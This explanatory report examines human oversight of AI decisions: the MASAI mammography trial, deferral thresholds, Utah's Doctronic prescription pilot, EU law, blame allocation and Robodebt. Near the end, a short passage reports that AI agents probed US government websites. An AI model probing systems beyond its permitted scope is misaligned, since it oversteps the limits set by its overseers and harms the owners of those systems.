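The final results, published in January 2026, concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due. Many of these are cancers the screening missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This met the trial's test of non-inferiority, meaning AI-supported screening was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance.

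Several reports presented the difference as a 12 per cent reduction, which overstates the evidence. The rates correspond to about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. AusDoc also reported 27 per cent fewer interval cancers of the generally more aggressive types and 21 per cent fewer large tumours, but these figures are based on even fewer women.

The evidence is stronger that the new arrangement saved work without losing accuracy. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 29 per cent more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. Removing the second reader from every scan would have cut it by only 50 per cent, so most women in the AI group must have had a single reader. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast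 cancers*, false positives did not increase.

The trial tested the routing and the marks on the scans together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't support removing radiologists, because at least one read every scan. A hospital could cite it as a reason to give some scans more human attention than others, an arrangement that most respondents to Pew's survey could accept.

### Grounds for review that confidence leaves out

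The obvious response to a dangerous decision is to demand more confidence before letting DocBot make it. This has less effect than one might expect. If an error in some kind of case is L times as harmful as an ordinary one, the cost of review matters less by comparison, and DocBot should defer when

1 − c > h + k/L

With the earlier figures, DocBot needs a confidence of at least 0.90 to keep a case when L = 1, and 0.918 when L = 10. The threshold never exceeds 0.92, however large L becomes, because the doctor's errors are as harmful as DocBot's, so high stakes don't justify preferring a doctor who is more likely to be wrong.

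High stakes are a reason to pay for a better review. Suppose two doctors working together err in only 2 per cent of cases but cost twice as much as one (h = 0.02, k = 0.04). When L is 1, the threshold is 0.94, and the case at 0.97 stays with DocBot. When L is 10, the threshold rises to 0.976, and the case goes to the two doctors. MASAI's use of a second radiologist for the riskiest scans follows the same logic.

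The formula compares a decision by DocBot now with a decision by the doctor now, but the doctor may also be able to put off the decision, which matters when the harm is irreversible. Before a patient's infected foot is amputated, the doctor can try another antibiotic for a day, repeat a test or call a surgeon. A hospital could reasonably require a person's approval for every amputation, even if DocBot were very confident and usually right.

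A model bases its confidence estimates on the cases it learned from, so they are less dependable in unfamiliar circumstances. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) found that confidence estimates became less accurate as data moved further from what a model had seen in training. DocBot could give a confidence of 0.97 to a plan for a patient with a disease that did not exist when its developers trained it. The hospital needs separate warning signs, such as a drug that is new to the market, a patient younger than any in the training data, or two records that contradict each other.

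Some decisions depend on the patient's values, such as whether to give a frail 85-year-old more chemotherapy. In these cases it makes little sense to talk about the probability that an answer is right. They should go to a doctor however confident DocBot is, and the doctor should ask what the patient wants, because otherwise the doctor's choice would be no better than DocBot's.

The patient may also object to a plan. Her objection is often evidence that the plan is wrong, because she may know that she stopped taking a drug last month or that the file confuses her with her sister. It can deserve an answer even when DocBot is right, and some laws entitle her to one. But a hospital should not rely on objections to find errors. Patients who are very ill, speak another language or don't know that software wrote the plan are less likely to object, even though their plans are at least as likely to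 contain errors.

BetterTogether could therefore check these grounds first and apply the confidence rule to the remaining cases. Each ground takes up some of the doctors' time, and if the list covered most patients, the doctors would go back to skimming every plan.

### What the human needs in order to help

Sending the right case to a person achieves little if she can't act on it. Sterz, Baum and colleagues proposed four conditions for an effective overseer in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024).

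- **Causal power:** She can change the system's output or its effects. A doctor lacks this power if the pharmacy has already given out the drug when she sees the plan.
- **Access to the relevant facts:** She knows enough about the patient, the output and the system's weaknesses to recognise a problem. A summary written by DocBot may omit the very fact that DocBot overlooked.
- **Self-control:** She can decide for herself and act on her decision. Exhaustion at the end of a night shift can take this away.
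- **Fitting intentions:** She wants to reduce the risks she is there to reduce. A bonus for clearing 60 cases an hour gives her a different aim.

Sterz and colleagues argued that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. But if a hospital names a doctor as overseer and gives her only twenty seconds per plan, it makes her the person to blame without making patients safer. Gaube and colleagues similarly warned of oversight that gives people responsibility but not the ability to prevent harm.

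Nobody can meet these conditions for thousands of plans a day. Gaube and colleagues' framework offers an alternative by dividing oversight into three layers, only one of which requires a person to deal with individual outputs.

| Layer | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Halt, change or override single outputs before they cause harm | A radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient |
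| Systemic | Watch performance over many cases, then retrain or redesign the system or change how staff use it | A designer notices that accuracy is drifting and has the model retrained |
| Compliance | Enforce regulations and contracts | A hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining |

A hospital could use the systemic and compliance layers for routine plans and have doctors review the rest. But designers learn about many of DocBot's mistakes from the doctors who correct them. If the doctors stopped reading routine plans, the hospital would depend on random checks to notice a rise in errors.

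### Shrinking review in Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has written such a reduction into an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions. The state temporarily waived some licensing rules for a pilot that began in January 2026. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The system then checks her prescription against Surescripts, a prescription database, and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in her health. It may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

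The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed despite its title, sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | How often the AI approves, how often physicians agree, and technical failures |
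| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

Press accounts of these terms differ. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described the second phase as a 10 per cent sample. The state's account matches the agreement more closely. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that clinicians would review prescriptions soon after issue in phase two and a random sample in phase three.

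The agreement also includes several of the reasons for human review that the system's confidence doesn't capture. The system must pass a case to a physician if the information conflicts, the case is clinically complex, or Surescripts shows a different dose. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one.

The scheme has not yet reduced human review. Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. In October 2026, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?*, a Hungarian news report, also described a physician approving every recommended renewal.

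In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately and complaining that they had learned of the agreement only after the fact. The state refused, mainly because a physician was reviewing every renewal.

How good that answer is depends on the review. In phase one, the physicians have causal power, since no renewal reaches the pharmacy without their approval. Their access to the facts is weaker because, according to Fierce Healthcare, they judged whether a renewal was appropriate from information the AI had gathered. A physician can see from this information that a recommendation does not fit the patient's answers, but not that the patient forgot to mention a kidney problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require the pilot to have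 access to patients' existing health records, which would give reviewers a source of information besides the AI. The physicians also work for Doctronic, which profits if the pilot advances, although the state has begun an independent review.

### What record would justify less review

Doctronic's published results cover the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reported that the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. For the other 9 per cent, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician approved 97 per cent of the recommended renewals.

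The second figure is biased in Doctronic's favor because a second physician could approve renewals that the first had questioned, but nobody rechecked the renewals that the first had approved, some of which might have failed. A fair test would send the second physician a random mix of questioned and approved renewals without revealing the first physician's decisions.

Neither percentage is an error rate, because physicians can agree with a wrong recommendation or question a right one. The state also needs to know how serious the disagreements were. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, Doctronic had rated all the disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", and nobody had reported a serious safety incident.

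A clean record over a small number of cases is weak evidence about rare dangers. If reviewers check n renewals and find none dangerous, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate of dangerous renewals is below about 3/n.

| Renewals checked, none dangerous | The true rate could be as high as | Dangerous renewals in every 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
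| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

These limits assume that the reviewers would have recognised every dangerous renewal. If they recognised only half, the limits would double.

A total of 250 patients also doesn't account for large differences between drugs. The agreement lists about 190 drugs in nine classes, from vitamin C to apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. An even split would put about 28 patients in each class, and even if all 28 cases went well, the true rate of dangerous cases could still be 10 per cent. The version that Axios reported, with 250 prescriptions per class, would be much safer. A state could also let vitamins move to phase two early and keep blood thinners in phase one until they had a long record of their own.

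The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase but sets no thresholds for passing. The Utah Department of Commerce wrote that "consistent safety" must come before phase two, but didn't define it. If officials choose the standard after seeing the results, they will be under pressure to find that the results meet it. They could announce in advance that a drug class leaves phase one when, for example, independent physicians with access to health records have checked 1,000 of its renewals and found none dangerous.

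The record should include deliberate attempts to make the system fail, since honest patients rarely test it this way. An outside team that tried found potential vulnerabilities, though the state judged that the pilot's safeguards substantially limited the danger to typical users. The record should also include evidence of a benefit, because without one there is no reason to accept even a small added risk. At three months the state had anecdotes about convenience but no robust evidence of a benefit.

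The amount of evidence needed before reducing human review depends on how much harm an error could cause. In October 2026 Utah let another company, Nolla Health, use AI to write first prescriptions for acne. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and those for the next 400 in weekly batches afterwards, then samples at least 10 per cent a month. Even if the first 100 cases contain no errors, the true error rate could still be 3 per cent. That may be tolerable for eight creams and gels whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but not for a blood thinner.

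Utah also seems to have tightened its procedures. A physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee Nolla's reviews, which makes the reviewers' intentions easier to trust. Two other companies in the new round, August AI and Expect Fitness, need written approval from regulators before reducing human oversight. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that outside evaluators will take part in the expanded programme.

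### When full review should return

Utah can end the Doctronic agreement at any time and for any reason, and its officials have said they can also modify the pilot if it misses safety benchmarks. The agreement doesn't list events that would automatically return the system to an earlier phase. Three kinds of event would be reasonable triggers.

The most obvious reason to tighten oversight is a dangerous renewal that a careful physician would have stopped. Ending the whole pilot over one case would be excessive, but renewals of that drug could go back to advance review until someone finds the cause. A cluster of milder signals, such as pharmacists suddenly referring twice as many renewals to physicians, could prompt the same response.

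A change to the system should count too, even if nothing has gone wrong. The AI did not approve 28 per cent of cases, and physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31 per cent of those. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If it did, the 91 per cent agreement rate would describe a more cautious system than the one in use. It is also doubtful that the referrals physicians considered too cautious were mistakes. If a review costs a fiftieth as much as an error, a referral can be worthwhile even when the physician is unlikely to find anything.

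The third trigger is a change outside the system, such as a new safety warning about a drug. The system may keep applying the old guideline as confidently as before, so renewals of that drug should go back to physicians until the developers have updated and retested the system.

These triggers work only if someone notices the problem, and sampling can be slow to reveal it. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and an update makes 1 per cent of them dangerous, so that about ten dangerous renewals go out in the first month. A 5 per cent sample has only a 39 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a 10 per cent sample has a 63 per cent chance. Reviewers could improve these odds without reading more cases by sampling blood thinners more heavily than vitamins. They could also check many more renewals in the weeks after an update.

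Returning to full review also requires physicians. A company that reviews 5 per cent of renewals would suddenly have to review 20 times as many, probably using physicians with little recent practice. Unless it keeps enough physicians available, it will have to stop accepting requests, and patients who rely on it could run out of medicine. The state could require a plan for this before phase three begins, while the company still has its reviewers.

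## Law, appeals and responsibility for errors

Utah set its terms for human review in agreements with individual companies. The European Union has general rules on when an organisation may make a decision without human involvement, what human overseers must be able to do, and what people can demand when a decision goes against them.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person doesn't invoke it, with three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

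An organisation that uses an exception must still let the patient obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Because health data have extra protection, AutoMedica would generally need the patient's explicit consent, or a law that serves a substantial public interest, before DocBot could decide her treatment alone.

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by arguing that someone else makes the final decision. The CJEU considered this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German agency that uses personal data to predict whether people will repay loans, and gives banks the resulting scores. A woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her asked to see her data and have some of it erased. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It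 also said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in this way. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have owed the applicant an explanation because it had not made the loan decision, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

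The ruling relies on a factual finding about what banks did with the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The court did not specify how often people must follow a score before the score counts as the decision. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overruled about a third of their software's flags, so their score was less decisive than SCHUFA's. But the rate of agreement is a poor test by itself, since a high rate can come from careless reviewers or from a good system.

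Article 22 gives people the right to contest a decision only if it was made without meaningful human involvement. An AutoMedica patient who consented to automated treatment would therefore have this right, while a BetterTogether patient whose doctor properly reviewed the plan would not. The BetterTogether patient could still refuse the treatment or complain under other laws, but a rejected job applicant may have fewer alternatives. An employer who adds a human reviewer could leave the applicant with fewer rights than before.

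PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, guidance from a European research project, states that where this right applies, the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds. This could make an appeal more useful than a routine check, because the person can supply a fact the system never had.

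The wording of Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed amending it as part of a package to simplify digital law. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the proposed changes to the article's structure. Member states have since agreed a negotiating position on the GDPR, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks with the European Parliament would begin only once the Parliament had agreed its own position.

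### What the AI Act adds

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems even when they only advise a person. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

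| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| **What it covers** | Significant decisions made solely by automated means | High-risk AI systems, whether they decide or advise |
| **Who has the main duty** | The organisation responsible for the decision | The system's provider |
| **What the decision subject can demand** | Human intervention, a hearing for her view and a way to contest the decision, if an exception permits automation | Nothing directly, though Article 86 gives a right to an explanation of some decisions |
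| **When it applies** | Since May 2018 | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

A doctor could have every ability that Article 14 lists and still miss half of DocBot's errors. The article sets no minimum detection rate and does not require hospitals to show that their doctors' reviews improve decisions. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the Act allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The second person adds little protection if both tend to make the same mistakes.

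These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Until then, regulators cannot penalise companies for breaching Article 14, and courts have no cases about such breaches from which to develop a standard for effective oversight.

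### Telling a review from a signature

European guidelines on the GDPR state that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), turns this into questions an organisation can ask about its own reviewers.

Several of the questions concern what the reviewer knows. Software may flag a payment as possible fraud because somebody misplaced a comma, or because the address field is empty for a person whose address is legally protected. It may rate a warehouse worker as an underperformer because he arrived late one day after going to the dentist. A reviewer can correct these mistakes only if she is allowed to look beyond the software's data and give weight to what she finds. The AP warned that if she is not free to do this, the law may still treat the decision as solely automated.

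Other questions are about the reviewer's freedom to disagree with the system. In one of the AP's examples, a manager sees at once that an automated warning about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but he cannot correct the system because nobody has told him how. In another, a firm that assesses insurance claims instructs its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often.

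Both problems arose in Poland's job centres, where an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to change a person's group, but the EDPS reported that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. It also found that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

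The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) advised organisations to presume that a system is deciding on its own when staff rely heavily on its recommendations, and to apply effective oversight. Its example was police in Durham, England, who used software to predict whether suspects would reoffend. Officers had the final say on each suspect but frequently followed the software. The EDPS was giving advice on good practice, not interpreting the law, so its presumption does not bind a court.

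The AP also suggested ways to find out whether reviewers are thinking for themselves. Reviewers can decide some cases before the algorithm does, so that the organisation can compare the answers. The organisation can also add randomly chosen people to those the algorithm has flagged, because a reviewer who knows that every file was flagged has a reason to see fraud in all of them. The colour of a score can also influence reviewers, since red may imply guilt.

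An organisation could arrange oversight well and still get poor decisions. The EDPS described an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness, which more time and authority would not have changed.

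### Whether to require oversight or evidence

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that they can do harm. People generally cannot perform the checks that the policies expect of them, yet the promise of a check makes it easier to adopt a flawed system. An agency can weaken objections to an algorithm by promising that an official will review every decision, even though nobody has shown that the review works. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and the supplier can blame the official.

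The EDPS cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system designed to recommend cancer treatments, as a case in which the providers relied on doctors to catch errors. Some of its recommendations were unsafe or incorrect, but many doctors did not have the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it confidently.

Green proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for the decision at all and show by experiment that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Under this procedure, a public hospital would test its doctors on DocBot's plans before using the plans to treat patients, and publish how many errors the doctors corrected and how many they introduced.

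This would delay good systems too. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI usually do better than people alone, so patients could suffer while a hospital gathered its evidence. The evidence would also go out of date whenever the developer updated DocBot. And Green's test is stricter than the one most agencies apply to their staff, whose unaided decisions may never have been tested in an experiment.

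Johann Laux started from the same doubts about reviewers but reached a different conclusion in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Because democracies do not assume that officials will be competent and honest, they limit officials' powers and terms, make them give reasons, and let courts overturn their decisions. Laux argued for treating the overseers of AI the same way, through justification, limited mandates, collective decisions, limited powers, legal accountability and transparency. At BetterTogether, doctors might have to record why they changed or approved a high-risk plan, take turns as overseers, decide the most dangerous cases in pairs, and be checked by someone outside the hospital.

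Laux hoped that these arrangements would make trust well placed, because the public would depend less on any one overseer's virtue. His reasoning resembles Knowles and Richards' theory of institutional trust, and like theirs it rests on political and social theory instead of tests. Each new check needs competent people, whose work someone may have to check.

Green and Laux agree that oversight cannot depend on the reviewer alone. They differ mainly in that Green would require evidence that oversight works before an agency uses the system, while Laux would let the agency rely on institutions to catch failures as they occur. Green's approach seems safer where errors are irreversible or hard to notice, because later correction would come too late. Laux's could be enough where errors are small, visible and easy to undo.

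Both approaches become more complicated if the reviewer is there for reasons other than accuracy. *Interactive workshop* (2025), from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, summarises the roles that Crootof, Kaminski and Price identified in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). Besides correcting errors, a person may limit the damage from bad outcomes, give reasons, treat people with dignity, accept legal or moral responsibility, usefully slow the system down, preserve jobs, or signal that somebody has done regulatory work.

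An organisation needs to know which of these purposes it wants a reviewer to serve, because they require different things. A doctor who is there to explain a plan needs time with the patient and may never have to override DocBot. A doctor who is there to slow the process cannot also have a target of 60 plans an hour. Green's demand for evidence could apply to most of these purposes too. For example, the organisation could ask patients whether they felt anyone had listened. A reviewer whose main function is to signal that oversight exists is the hardest to defend, since this is the false reassurance that worried Green.

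### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the moral and legal impact of a failure, but that this protects the technology and its makers at the operator's expense.

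In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver behind the wheel had been watching a television show on her phone, according to the EDPS. American crash investigators faulted her distraction but also found that Uber did not adequately ensure that she was supervising the car. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

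The safety driver had neglected her job, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly, watching a machine for hours in case she had to intervene. The company also chose the software and decided how closely to monitor its drivers, so it, unlike her, could have prevented the next distracted driver from causing a crash.

Experiments suggest that the public may divide blame in a similar way. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues described fatal accidents in cars controlled jointly by a human and a machine. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. A doctor who fails to catch DocBot's mistake is in a comparable position, because both have erred before the patient is harmed.

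Fear of blame may also affect how doctors review AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. Physicians who accepted AI advice to give standard care faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. Rejecting AI advice to give unusual care, and giving standard care instead, brought no similar protection. A doctor who wants to avoid being sued would therefore have an extra reason to sign a conventional plan from DocBot, even if she had doubts.

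Both experiments used short hypothetical cases, whereas real juries hear expert witnesses and deliberate. The results still make it risky to assign responsibility according to how people feel after an accident. The AP warned that reviewers may stop challenging an algorithm if they are held accountable for every wrong decision. But a reviewer who faces no consequences for never reading the files has less reason to read them. A hospital could hold reviewers responsible for how they carry out the review, and take responsibility for the workload, the software and the errors that a careful reviewer would also have missed.

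### Robodebt

Between 2016 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The system compared people's annual income in tax office records with the income they had reported each fortnight to Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits. If the figures differed and the person did not provide an accepted explanation, the system could spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculate a debt from the result.

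Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income while claiming. Her annual income of A$26,000 averaged A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would calculate that she had failed to report A$1,000 for every fortnight on benefits and owed money.

Robodebt matched data and applied a fixed formula rather than learning from examples, so it was not AI in the modern sense. Its arithmetic could be correct and the debt still wrong, because it used average earnings, while the law based benefits on what people had earned in each fortnight. A more advanced model that applied the same rule would have made the same mistake.

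The government had also removed much of the work that staff used to do before a mismatch became a debt. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 cases a year. At its peak, the new scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to disprove the debts themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. According to the EDPS, employees remained formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets rewarded volume.

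Careful staff could have helped people who had evidence of their real earnings, but an employee who only repeated the calculation would have got the same answer. Only someone with the authority to reject the formula could have stopped the scheme. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not comply with the law.

Appeals did not stop the averaging of incomes either. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an averaged income could not prove a debt. Decisions at that level were not normally published, and the government did not challenge his reasoning at a higher level, where a decision would have been. It went on averaging other people's incomes. A successful appeal could cancel one person's debt while thousands of others, who did not know of the ruling, paid theirs.

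In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone. Days later it conceded a test case in the Federal Court, which declared Deanna Amato's debt unlawful. In 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million to 373,000 people. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal, and it strongly criticised ministers and senior officials. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

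Blame therefore moved above the clerks who had processed the notices, although Elish's argument might suggest that it would stop with them. This took a court case and a public inquiry that could compel witnesses, and by then the scheme had been over for more than three years. Most organisations that misuse an algorithm will never face such an inquiry.

### Whether trust comes back

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) asked participants to judge someone accused of wrongdoing in an earlier job. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation was about competence, but a denial worked better when it was about integrity. Denial lost this advantage if evidence of guilt appeared later. The Australian government defended Robodebt for years before the evidence against it became overwhelming, so, judging by these results, its later apologies had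 much more trust to restore.

Organisations have more to repair than an individual does. In *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure* (2009), Gillespie and Dietz argued that they must both put controls in place to prevent a repetition and give people positive evidence of ability, benevolence and integrity. Refunds compensate those who lost money under Robodebt but do neither by themselves, so a former claimant might accept a refund and still distrust Centrelink.

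When a company discloses a failure late, people may question its honesty as well as its competence. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest AI models hours after disclosing that its AI agents had probed US government websites. The incidents had happened over the summer. A company may need time to investigate before it can give an accurate account, but outsiders who learn of a failure late cannot tell whether it was investigating or hoping nobody would notice. They also have reason to wonder what else it has not disclosed.

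Outside evaluators could make the public less dependent on what a company chooses to disclose. In the same month, Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in its work, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. How much this helps will depend on who can dismiss the evaluators and whether they can publish unwelcome findings without permission. These are still only promises, so their effect on trust, if any, can't yet be judged.

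The evidence on appeals is mixed. In Yurrita and colleagues' loan study, a right to contest improved people's view of the procedure. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, a large online experiment on social-media moderation, Kristen Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several designs for appealing against an unfavourable decision. None made people see the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal. One possible reason is that some participants, in their written appeals, objected to the use of automation or to the purpose of the moderation, which no appeal against a single decision could change.

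The evidence for disclosure is somewhat better, but it has limits. In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec studied students whose grades were calculated by an algorithm from peer assessments. Those who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of how it worked. Giving them more detail about the calculation eroded their trust again.

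Hospitals have tried disclosure after much more serious failures. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation where it was at fault. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) reported that lawsuits then fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient encounters. Patients may have sued less because they trusted the hospital more, or because they had already received an explanation and a payment. The study had no comparison group, so other changes in the same period could also have contributed.

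The closest evidence on audits concerns people who have not yet experienced a failure. Bracic and colleagues found that regulatory approval made respondents more likely to choose an AI diagnosis, and most of the job and loan applicants Vereschak and colleagues interviewed cared who had issued a certificate. Neither study shows that an audit can restore the trust of someone an AI system has already harmed. A direct test would measure people's trust before and after a failure, randomly assign them an appeal, the results of an independent audit, a full account of the error or no remedy, and then measure their trust again.
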